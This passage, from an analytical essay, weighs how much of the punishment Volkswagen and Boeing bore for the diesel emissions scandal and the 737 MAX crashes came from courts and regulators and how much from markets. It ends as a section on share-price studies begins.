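- $1.2 billion to Volkswagen's American dealers;
- about $0.6 billion to 44 states for misleading their consumers.

These payments total about $20.5 billion. A little over half went to owners and dealers, who had done business with Volkswagen. About a quarter went to governments, and the rest was for reducing pollution.

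None of the settlements paid people for having breathed the exhaust. The government sized the trust to offset all the excess nitrogen oxides, which gives the public cleaner air in future. But a child who had an asthma attack in 2012 gets nothing from a new school bus in 2019, which may run in a different town. No court could have identified the victims anyway. Epidemiologists can estimate that the cars caused 59 deaths, but they can't identify the people who died because of the exhaust, and a plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant probably caused the plaintiff's own injury.

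Volkswagen also received assets in return for some of the money it paid. It took back several hundred thousand used cars, many of which it repaired and resold. The $2 billion penalty funded Electrify America, a charging company that Volkswagen set up and owned.

Barrett and colleagues put the social cost of the deaths up to 2015 at about $450 million. Volkswagen paid about 45 times that amount in the United States, and the two pollution funds alone came to more than ten times the $450 million. A cost of $450 million would not have been unusual for a large carmaker. The total was so large because Volkswagen had deceived customers, who could sue together, and the government, which could charge a penalty for every car.

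### More cars and smaller penalties in Europe

European owners at first got repairs but no money. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts that after talks with the European Commission in 2016, Volkswagen promised to repair all the affected cars by autumn 2017 and offered a two-year warranty. It refused to pay compensation, arguing that a software update solved the problem without making the cars any worse. The same paper attributes the difference from the United States to European law, which left the approval and supervision of cars to the member states. No European regulator could therefore do what the EPA did. How owners were treated also depended on the rules for lawsuits. An American class action covers every owner who does not opt out, but most Europeans had to sue individually or join a group.

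Germany created a new kind of group action in 2018, largely because of the scandal. Its consumer federation used it to obtain a settlement of up to €830 million in 2020, which gave owners between €1,350 and €6,257 each. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen had deliberately deceived its buyers. They could return the car for a refund, minus a charge for the distance driven, so someone who had driven a long way while the case went on might get little.

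Volkswagen settled with about 91,000 English and Welsh owners for £193 million in 2022, and with Dutch owners' groups in July 2025. A French class action continues on behalf of up to a million owners and lessees. Volkswagen reports about 5,000 individual lawsuits still pending in Germany.

German prosecutors took more money than the owners' group did. Volkswagen paid €1 billion in 2018, and its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche paid €800 million and €535 million. Only €14 million of the €2.3 billion was a fine in the strict sense, although newspapers called all of it fines. German law capped the fine at €5 million for each company, and the rest was profit that prosecutors confiscated. Volkswagen's €1 billion went to the state of Lower Saxony, which is home to the company's headquarters and is also one of its main shareholders, with a fifth of the voting rights.

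The German case may also protect Volkswagen from further punishment. In February 2026 the company faced an indictment in Paris for seriously deceiving customers and for environmental crimes. It contests the charges and argues that European law forbids punishing it twice, because the €1 billion German fine already covered the cars sold in France. According to Volkswagen, courts and authorities in countries including Spain, Belgium and Austria have accepted this argument. If the French court does too, France will be unable to fine the company for about a million affected cars.

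In October 2026 the news agency dpa-AFX reported, in *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, that the scandal had cost Volkswagen about €33 billion by the company's own account. Volkswagen paid about €18 billion of that in the United States, at the exchange rates of the time, or roughly $35,000 for each of its 590,000 affected cars there. Everything else, including repairs and lawyers, comes to about €1,400 for each affected car in the rest of the world, where the exhaust killed more people than it did in the United States.

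### What the EU's court requires

European courts have since widened the rules to cover less blatant devices. Many diesels have a thermal window, a setting that reduces emission controls when the air is too cold or too warm. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a setting that keeps the controls fully on only between 15°C and 33°C is a defeat device. Carmakers had argued that such settings protect the engine, but the court rejected this defence for settings that reduce the controls for most of the year in normal European weather. In 2023 it ruled that buyers can claim damages even when the carmaker was only negligent.

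On 1 August 2025 the court ruled in another Volkswagen case. It rejected the company's defence that it could not be blamed for a mistake about the law because the German licensing authority had approved such devices or would have done so. However, the court allowed national courts to deduct the value of the owner's use of the car and to cap damages at 15% of the purchase price (€4,500 for a €30,000 car), as long as the compensation remains adequate. The ruling made it easier for European owners to win, but confirmed that they could receive much less than Americans had.

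All these claims belong to car buyers, while people who only breathe the air have had to challenge the regulator. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, sued the licensing authority for approving a Volkswagen software update that still contained a thermal window. It won in 2023, and a higher court dismissed the appeals in September 2025, though Volkswagen and the authority are trying to take the case further. A final victory could force Volkswagen to clean up more cars, but it would not compensate anyone for illness.

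Investors have the largest claims still open. They are seeking about €8.6 billion, arguing that Volkswagen should have warned them sooner. Volkswagen expects to win these lawsuits and has set aside nothing for them. Its provision for all other legal risks from the scandal had shrunk to about €0.4 billion by the end of 2025. If the investors win, Volkswagen's current shareholders will in effect be paying former shareholders.

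### The managers

Several Volkswagen managers and engineers received prison sentences, while nobody received one after Deepwater Horizon. American courts sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in 2017 and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with the regulators, to seven years. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

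In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four appealed, and their convictions were still not final when the last big trial began in the same city on 24 November 2026, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports. Prosecutors accuse six more former managers and employees of knowing about the software and failing to stop the sale of the cars. According to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, the court has scheduled more than 150 hearing days up to December 2028, thirteen years after the cheating became public. The court suspended Winterkorn's trial because of his health and may never resume it.

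Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, is the most senior person with a final conviction. A Munich court gave him a suspended sentence in 2023 and ordered him to pay €1.1 million, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal in December 2025.

Volkswagen also settled its damages claims against its own managers in 2021 for about €288 million, most of which the managers' insurers paid. Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. Lawyers for the shareholders who challenged the deal say the damage attributed to Stadler was about €300 million, but Volkswagen said he could not afford to pay more. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court in Celle declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's deal invalid because the company had not told them enough about his wealth. Volkswagen can still try to appeal. Even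 if both payments stand, the two men will have covered less than 0.05% of the €33 billion.

### The English judgment on other carmakers

On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims that about 1.6 million diesel owners had brought against carmakers other than Volkswagen. The trial examined twenty sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), defines a defeat device as one that senses the test and has the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Proof that a car was dirtier on the road was therefore not enough to show that it had a defeat device. Both sides agreed that the law did not require these cars to meet the test's limits outside the test.

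On this definition, most of the claims failed. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) counts three vehicles with illegal devices, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. (The court's summary lists the Mercedes device, although Just Auto reported that nothing was upheld against Mercedes.) The judge, Sara Cockerill, also declined to follow several of the EU court's later rulings, which no longer bind English courts. Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers that represented some of the carmakers, says she thought the rulings contained errors and that she had better technical evidence. Under a broader definition, the court would have found illegal devices in cars from every lead manufacturer.

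A thermal window that does not detect the test can therefore be illegal in Germany and legal in England. Volkswagen's original software would be illegal under either rule, because it was built to recognise the test. But the company faces newer English claims over other diesel models, and England's narrow definition should help it defend against them.

Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). She had found that buyers can in principle sue over a breach of the emission rules, and the court scheduled another trial for October 2026 to decide how much, if anything, they are owed for the few proven breaches. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told a London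 court it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing. The owners may also have to pay the carmakers, who have asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs. The owners' side has warned that its insurance might not cover that, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

Mercedes's argument may well be right about many drivers. A car that emits too much nitrogen oxide drives as well as a clean one and may even use less fuel. Its exhaust mostly harms other people, who are not among the 1.6 million claimants unless they own one of the cars.

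### What investors lost

Volkswagen's preference shares, the kind that investors trade most, closed at €162 on the Friday when the EPA announced the cheating. By the following Tuesday they had dropped to €106, and by 2 October to about €92. German shares in general fell by about 4% over that fortnight. Volkswagen had been worth roughly €80 billion, and after allowing for the wider market it lost about €30 billion. The subtraction then gives:

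reputational loss = €30 billion − €33 billion = −€3 billion

A negative result doesn't mean that the scandal improved Volkswagen's reputation, because tax relief reduced the real cost to shareholders by several billion euros, which would turn the result positive. Investors also had to guess the size of the legal bill, which Credit Suisse analysts thought that autumn could be anything from €23 billion to €78 billion. Depending on the guess, the fall in Volkswagen's market value was either slightly more than the expected legal bill or much less. As with BP, there is no sign of a market penalty nearly as large as the legal one.

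### Whether buyers minded the pollution or the lie

Volkswagen's worldwide sales hardly suffered. The group delivered 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, more than in either of the two previous years, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. In the United States the Volkswagen brand sold about 12% fewer cars in 2016 than in 2014, but the loss of its diesels could account for the whole fall. Diesels had made up more than a fifth of its American sales, and it had stopped selling them because the regulators would not approve them.

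American buyers seem to have turned against other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, a 2017 working paper by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, estimated that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart about 105,000 American sales, worth $5.2 billion. They used a model of how buyers choose between cars to estimate what these brands would have sold without the scandal. They then checked the result by comparing the change in the German brands' sales with the change at other carmakers.

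The published version, by Bachmann and colleagues (2023), gives a larger effect. The average buyer valued the other German cars $2,057 less after the scandal, and the brands' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. But BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold only about 5% fewer cars in the United States in 2016 than in 2015, so most of the estimated loss must be growth that the model predicts but that never happened. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because a different model of the American car market could give a much smaller number.

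The study helps separate two motives for avoiding German cars. Buyers who objected to dirty exhaust should have avoided diesels of every make but had no new reason to avoid a petrol BMW. Buyers who felt deceived might doubt German carmakers' other claims about their engineering, and avoid their petrol cars too. In the 2017 version, Bachmann and colleagues attribute most of the lost sales to damaged reputation. A shift away from diesels added to the loss, and buyers who left Volkswagen for another German brand offset some of it. The researchers also found that social media comments and internet searches fitted this explanation. Distrust therefore seems to have reduced sales more than concern about pollution did.

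But the two motives overlap. Volkswagen had advertised its diesels as clean, and the Federal Trade Commission sued it over those advertisements. Some customers had paid extra to pollute less, so for them the lie was about pollution. Money also mattered. *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* found that after the disclosure, owners put more used Volkswagen diesels up for sale and asked lower prices for those most likely to contain the software. They might have done so out of guilt, but they might equally have feared that the repair would harm the car or that a city would ban it.

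If American buyers were mainly reacting to deception, their behavior fits the standard account of market penalties. Their reaction also penalized the wrong companies. BMW and Mercedes-Benz lost sales because of what Volkswagen had done, and Volkswagen did not have to compensate them.

### Volkswagen's ledger

The amounts are before tax. The "other costs" are the €33 billion minus the entries above them, with dollars converted to euros at the exchange rates of the time.

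| Entry | Amount | Who made Volkswagen pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and confiscated profits | United States $4.3 billion; Germany €2.3 billion | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Funds to reduce pollution | $4.9 billion in the United States | Regulators and courts |
| Compensation to people who breathed the exhaust | None | Nobody |
| Compensation to car owners | United States more than $9.5 billion; German group settlement up to €0.8 billion; England and Wales £0.2 billion | Regulators and courts, or the threat of a suit |
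| American dealers and states | $1.8 billion | Courts, or the threat of a suit |
| Other costs, including repairs, other owners' claims and lawyers | About €11 billion | Mostly regulators and courts |
| **Total legal penalty** | **About €33 billion; investors claim a further €8.6 billion** | |
| Volkswagen's lost sales | No fall worldwide; about 12% fewer for the brand in the United States from 2014 to 2016 | Mostly regulators, who stopped the sale of diesels |
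| Other German carmakers' lost American sales | $5.2 billion in the 2017 estimate, a loss to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Customers |
| Further loss of market value | Between nothing and several billion euros | Investors |

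## The Boeing 737 MAX: who made the company pay

In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a new version of the airliner it had sold since the 1960s, because its rival Airbus was offering airlines a model that burned less fuel. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position changed how the aircraft flew. In a tight turn at high speed, which passenger flights do not make, the nose tended to pitch up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could have refused to approve the aircraft unless Boeing corrected this.

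Boeing corrected it with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in an ordinary climb, and do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

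### What Boeing hid from the FAA

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) describes how Boeing misled the FAA, in a statement of facts that Boeing has admitted. One group at the FAA decided whether the MAX was safe to fly, and another decided how much training pilots of the older 737 would need before flying it. Boeing wanted the second group to require only a course that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. The alternative was training in a full flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars and takes pilots away from paying flights.

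Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training too. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. So before the crashes, Boeing's customers were rewarding the company for keeping pilot training short.

In 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only in the high-speed turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covers take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the training group. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

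Boeing admitted that the two men then kept the change from the training group and got the group to delete MCAS from its report. (A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.) The FAA published the report in July 2017 and required only the computer course. Airlines' pilot manuals did not mention MCAS. Prosecutors calculated that Boeing saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training.

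### The months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own, but it did not ground the aircraft. Boeing began work on a software fix. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

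Airlines kept flying the MAX after the Lion Air crash, and Boeing kept delivering it. Ethiopian Airlines received one more than two weeks later, in mid-November 2018. That aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board.

Carlsmith reasoned that people tend not to use planes that visibly fail, but people went on using the MAX for another 132 days after its first crash. By the second crash, the MAX had flown roughly half a million times, so an airline that flew it every day would almost certainly have seen nothing go wrong. Its crash rate was far higher than that of other modern airliners, but no single airline could have learned that from its own experience. The FAA had estimated the danger and still let the MAX fly.

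China grounded the MAX on 11 March and Europe followed the next day. The FAA defended the aircraft until 13 March, when it became one of the last major regulators to act. It kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. To fix the aircraft, Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it compare the signals from both sensors (Fortune, 2025).

### The 2021 agreement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. The charge concerned only the deception of the FAA's training group, so the legal victim was the government. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who oversaw the case, ruled that the relatives of the dead were crime victims as well.

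Newspapers reported a settlement of $2.5 billion, made up of:

- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty;
- $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the MAX;
- $500 million for the families of the dead.

The penalty was less than a tenth of the total (Michigan Public, 2021) and exactly equalled the money Boeing had saved on training. The largest item, $1.77 billion for the airlines, added little or nothing to Boeing's costs. In a statement carried by AviTrader, Boeing described it as part of its "ongoing efforts" to compensate customers. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski report in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that Boeing recorded a new charge of only $743.6 million for the agreement, which is the penalty plus the families' fund. Boeing had evidently already set aside the airlines' money. The prosecution therefore added less than a third of the headline figure to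 Boeing's costs.

The prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, because they considered the misconduct limited to a few employees and found no sign that senior managers had taken part. Boeing, one of the country's largest defence contractors, also avoided a conviction, which could have barred it from new federal contracts.

Officials told the families' representative in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and later apologised for what they called a miscommunication. In 2023 O'Connor found that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families, but held that he had no power to change the agreement.

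### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets, and nobody had recorded it.

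In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Its findings concern the factory in general, but they closely resemble what happened with the door plug. The department found that Boeing's own risk assessments had identified out-of-sequence work as a danger, and that senior executives gave priority to moving aircraft through the factory. Boeing also received many reports that workers had removed parts without recording it, and hundreds of reports about improper use of the stamps that certify a job as complete. At the South Carolina plant that builds the 787, some workers had stamped unfinished jobs.

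The FAA's response probably cost Boeing more than the prosecutors' did. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for about three weeks, and Boeing took $443 million off its 2024 revenue to compensate airlines, according to its *Segment and Revenue Information*. The FAA also refused to let Boeing build the MAX any faster until the agency was satisfied with the quality of the work. Boeing (2025) announced only in October 2025 that the FAA had agreed to an increase, to 42 aircraft a month, whereas in early 2023 Boeing had hoped to reach about 50 a month by 2025 or 2026. By contrast, the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million in September 2025 for a group of violations that included the door plug. More than a dozen passenger lawsuits over the blowout were still pending in Washington state in August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

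### A rejected plea and a second deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. According to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024), it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor. Lawyers for some of the victims' families had asked for a fine of as much as $24.8 billion, based on a federal law that allows fines of up to twice the victims' loss. That was about fifty times this penalty and the earlier one combined.

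O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a clause requiring prosecutors to consider diversity when choosing the monitor. He later set a trial for June 2025.

The trial never took place, because on 29 May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million and another $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes. These sums add up to the $1.1 billion reported in headlines, but only $688 million of it went to the government and the families. The $455 million includes spending since July 2024, and Boeing would presumably have spent some of it anyway after the door plug blew out. Boeing would hire a consultant of its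 own choosing instead of having a monitor.

The department argued that a trial might end in an acquittal, leaving the families with nothing from the case. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026), Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported the deal and dozens more had not opposed it, but a smaller group fought it.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with much of that group's argument. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He called the supposed risk of an acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief lawyer had already signed a confession. But under the case law, a judge can refuse such a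 dismissal only if prosecutors have acted in bad faith or ignored the victims' rights, and O'Connor found they had done neither.

On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to decide whether dropping the case was in the public interest. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, which runs until at least the end of May 2027.

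### Individuals and families in court

Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, is the only person prosecutors put on trial over the crashes. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout Boeing, and O'Connor later observed that the government's own case against the company supported that claim.

Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claims that they had misled investors about the safety of the MAX. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for poor oversight, and the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million in 2021 to settle the case.

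Most families settled their own lawsuits in confidence. Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, so the few trials concerned only the size of the compensation:

- In November 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the widower of Shikha Garg, who worked for the United Nations.
- In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026) gives the breakdown: $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her company and $12 million for the family's grief.
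- In August 2026 a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, also a United Nations employee, as CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports. His widow is the Naoise Connolly Ryan named in the failed appeal.

The two funds that prosecutors negotiated total $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Each jury awarded at least ten times that amount. None of the awards includes punitive damages. The judge in the Stumo case dismissed the family's punitive claims against Boeing executives and suppliers, and the family's lawyers said they would appeal. Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen* reports that two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash are still open, and Newsbeast's *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια* reports that the last Lion Air suit settled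 in February 2026.

### What the grounding cost

The penalties that prosecutors and juries imposed were much smaller than Boeing's commercial losses. Airlines could not fly the MAXs they had or receive the ones they had ordered. Boeing kept building the plane, parked about 400 that it could not deliver, and stopped production for about four months in January 2020. Its deliveries of all models fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019.

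In January 2020, before the pandemic reached its customers, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion:

- $8.3 billion to compensate airlines, in cash, discounts and services;
- $6.3 billion because building the MAX more slowly made each aircraft more expensive;
- $4 billion for running a factory that was idle or nearly idle.

This is close to the $20 billion of direct costs that Carlsmith cites. Later figures are harder to interpret. AirInsight calculates that Boeing's annual revenue fell by $42.9 billion between 2018 and 2020 and that its debt rose from $13.9 billion to $63.6 billion, but the pandemic, which stopped most air travel in 2020, caused much of this. Boeing also lost money on delays to another aircraft, the 777X. The January 2020 estimate isolates the cost of the MAX better, although it leaves out some later costs. AirInsight reports that Boeing still had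 335 undelivered MAX aircraft in inventory two years later.

### Counting the grounding as law or as market

The $18.6 billion can support opposite conclusions about who punished Boeing, depending on what counts as a legal penalty. No court ordered most of it. Airlines negotiated their compensation under their purchase contracts, and the production costs were Boeing's own expenses. If legal penalties include only what Boeing paid or had to spend because of prosecutors, securities regulators and juries, the known amounts come to about $2.2 billion, or about 11% of a combined total of $20.8 billion. Also counting the $1.77 billion in airline compensation that prosecutors wrote into the 2021 agreement raises the share to 19%.

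These figures exclude the confidential settlements with families. Even at $10 million for each of the 346 people killed, the settlements would add only about $3.5 billion and bring the law's share, without the airlines' money, to a little under a quarter. By this count, Boeing's punishment appears to have come mainly from the market.

But the airlines claimed compensation because regulators had forbidden them to fly the aircraft, and Boeing could not deliver new ones for the same reason. If every cost that followed from the grounding is attributed to regulation, then regulation accounts for almost all of the $20.8 billion.

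Which count is better depends on what would have happened without the grounding orders. Let g be the fraction of the $18.6 billion that Boeing would then have avoided. The share that belongs to law and regulation is:

legal share = ($2.2 billion + g × $18.6 billion) ÷ $20.8 billion

The share is 11% if g is 0 and 100% if g is 1, and it passes one half when g reaches 0.44. A g of 0 means that airlines would have parked the aircraft for just as long on their own.

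The value of g is below 1, because several airlines, including Ethiopian, Aeroméxico and Brazil's Gol, stopped flying the MAX before their own governments told them to. But American and Southwest flew it until the FAA grounded it. Boeing had a software fix almost ready, and the FAA had planned to require it by April 2019. Without a grounding, airlines could have installed the fix and started flying again within perhaps three months. The FAA kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months, and in that time its test pilots found another fault, in the flight computers. If costs had grown evenly with time, three months out of 20 would make g 0.85 and the legal share 87%.

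That estimate assumes that airlines and passengers would have trusted Boeing's repair without a regulator's approval. If they hadn't, or if a third crash had driven customers away for good, Boeing might have lost more than it did. Airlines rely on the FAA to certify airliners because they don't employ enough engineers to do it themselves, so the FAA's order may partly have replaced a reaction that customers would otherwise have had to organise.

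Still, the second count fits the events better. In the 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash, customers were free to give up the aircraft, and almost all of them kept it. Boeing's large losses began when regulators grounded it.

### Why airlines did not leave

Airlines that wanted to punish Boeing could buy large numbers of similar aircraft only from Airbus. At the end of 2019, Airbus had unfilled orders for just over 6,000 aircraft in the A320 family, which competes with the MAX, and it had delivered 642 that year. At that rate, a customer at the back of the queue would have waited more than nine years. Airlines that fly only 737s, such as Southwest, would also have had to retrain pilots and mechanics and buy new spare parts.

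A few customers left anyway. Within two weeks of the second crash, the Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel its order for 49 aircraft, saying its passengers had lost confidence in the MAX. The Saudi airline flyadeal switched to Airbus in July 2019. But IAG, the parent company of British Airways, signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX aircraft in June 2019, while they were still grounded. A large buyer could expect a good price then, and it also had reason to keep Boeing in business as a competitor to Airbus.

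Most cancellations came in 2020, when customers withdrew more than 600 MAX orders. The regulators' grounding contributed here too, by delaying many deliveries by more than a year. Purchase contracts commonly allow an airline to cancel without penalty after such a delay. The pandemic gave airlines a strong reason to cancel, since they had few passengers and little cash. A cancellation in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of what the airline thought of Boeing's safety.

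Carlsmith's "tens of billions" in cancelled orders also overstates the penalty, because it counts lost sales rather than lost profit. If Boeing would have received about $50 million for each of 600 aircraft, it lost $30 billion in sales. At a profit margin of 10% to 15%, it would have lost $3 billion to $4.5 billion in profit. Counting $4 billion of lost profit as a market penalty would lower the legal share under the second count from 100% to about 84%.

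Even that loss was partly temporary, because Boeing sold many of the production slots again. According to CompositesWorld's *Boeing Q4 2021 results demonstrate 737 MAX recovery*, it gained 535 net commercial orders in 2021. United Airlines ordered another 100 MAX aircraft late in 2022. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, its most since 2018, and had more than 6,100 on order, according to Boeing (2026). It has not recovered the ground it lost to Airbus, but its queue, like Airbus's, is now about ten years long.

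Some customers are still trying to punish Boeing through the courts. Norwegian Air cancelled 92 MAX orders in 2020, and its subsidiaries are suing Boeing, alleging that it tricked them into buying the aircraft by exaggerating its safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that in August 2026 they were asking a judge to make a former Boeing executive testify.

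### Passengers and investors

In Boeing's own research in 2019, 40% of travellers said they were unwilling to fly on the MAX. This is weak evidence of what they would do when buying a ticket, since many people don't check the aircraft type and the alternative may cost more or leave at a worse time. Bookings don't show whether travellers avoided the plane either. The MAX began to return to service in December 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel, so a comparison with earlier bookings would mainly measure that reduction.

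Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% on the day of the Lion Air crash, but they recovered within two weeks and reached a record on 1 March 2019. After the Ethiopian crash they fell by 11.2% in two trading days while the American market rose by 1.8%, so they did about 13 percentage points worse than the market. Boeing had been worth about $240 billion, so its loss relative to the market was roughly $31 billion. The shares rose slightly when the FAA grounded the aircraft on the third day, probably because investors already expected the grounding.

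By the end of 2019 the shares were 23% below their price before the Ethiopian crash, and the market was 18% above its level then. That is a gap of about 41 percentage points, or nearly $100 billion. Subtracting the known bill of $20.8 billion gives:

reputational loss over two days = $31 billion − $21 billion = $10 billion

reputational loss to the end of 2019 = $98 billion − $21 billion = $77 billion

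The second figure is much larger than anything in the BP or Volkswagen cases, but much less reliable. A large company's shares can easily drift 20 points away from the market in ten months for unrelated reasons, and in 2019 rising technology shares lifted the market. Boeing also had other bad news that year, including delays to the 777X. The first figure has a different weakness. In March 2019 nobody knew that the grounding would last twenty months, so investors probably expected a bill far below $21 billion. If so, more than $10 billion of the early loss reflected fears about Boeing's future business.

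Even a large reputational loss would be weak evidence that markets punish companies for harming outsiders, because the crashes also hurt Boeing's customers. Investors also had reason to expect stricter regulators, slower approval of new models and years of lower production, and the law would be partly responsible for those losses.

### Boeing's ledger

The amounts are before tax and insurance. Of the two right-hand columns, the first classifies each entry by who set the payment, and the second counts everything that resulted from the grounding as regulatory.

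| Entry | Amount | By who set the payment | Grounding counted as regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | $0.7 billion: criminal $487 million, securities $200 million | Law | Law |
| Compensation to families | $0.94 billion in two funds; $0.1 billion in three verdicts; other settlements confidential | Law | Law |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | At least $0.46 billion | Law | Law |
| Compensation to airlines | $8.3 billion, apparently including the $1.77 billion in the 2021 agreement | Mostly market | Law |
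| Higher production costs and idle factory | $10.3 billion | Market | Law |
| **Total of known amounts** | **About $20.8 billion** | **Law 11%, or 19% with the $1.77 billion** | **Law almost 100%** |
| Profit on cancelled orders | Perhaps $3 billion to $4.5 billion, before Boeing resold the slots | Market | Market, though the grounding and the pandemic contributed |
| Further loss of market value, including lost profit on orders | From about $10 billion to $77 billion, very uncertain | Market | Partly law |
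| Grounding of the MAX 9 in 2024 | $0.4 billion to airlines, not in the total | Market | Law |

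## Share-price studies across many companies

The BP, Volkswagen and Boeing disasters were unusually large, and one company's share price is a noisy guide to who punished it. Suppose a share typically moves by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Some of these movements cancel out, so the total chance movement grows only with the square root of the number of days:

- 1.5% × √3 ≈ 2.6% over three days;
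- 1.5% × √34 ≈ 9% over the 34 trading days of BP's steepest fall;
- 1.5% × √200 ≈ 21% over the ten months behind the larger Boeing estimate.

Averaging the share-price movements of 100 such companies over three days reduces the chance movement to about 0.26%. Studies of many companies can therefore detect reputational losses too small to see in a single case.

### Polluters in the American press

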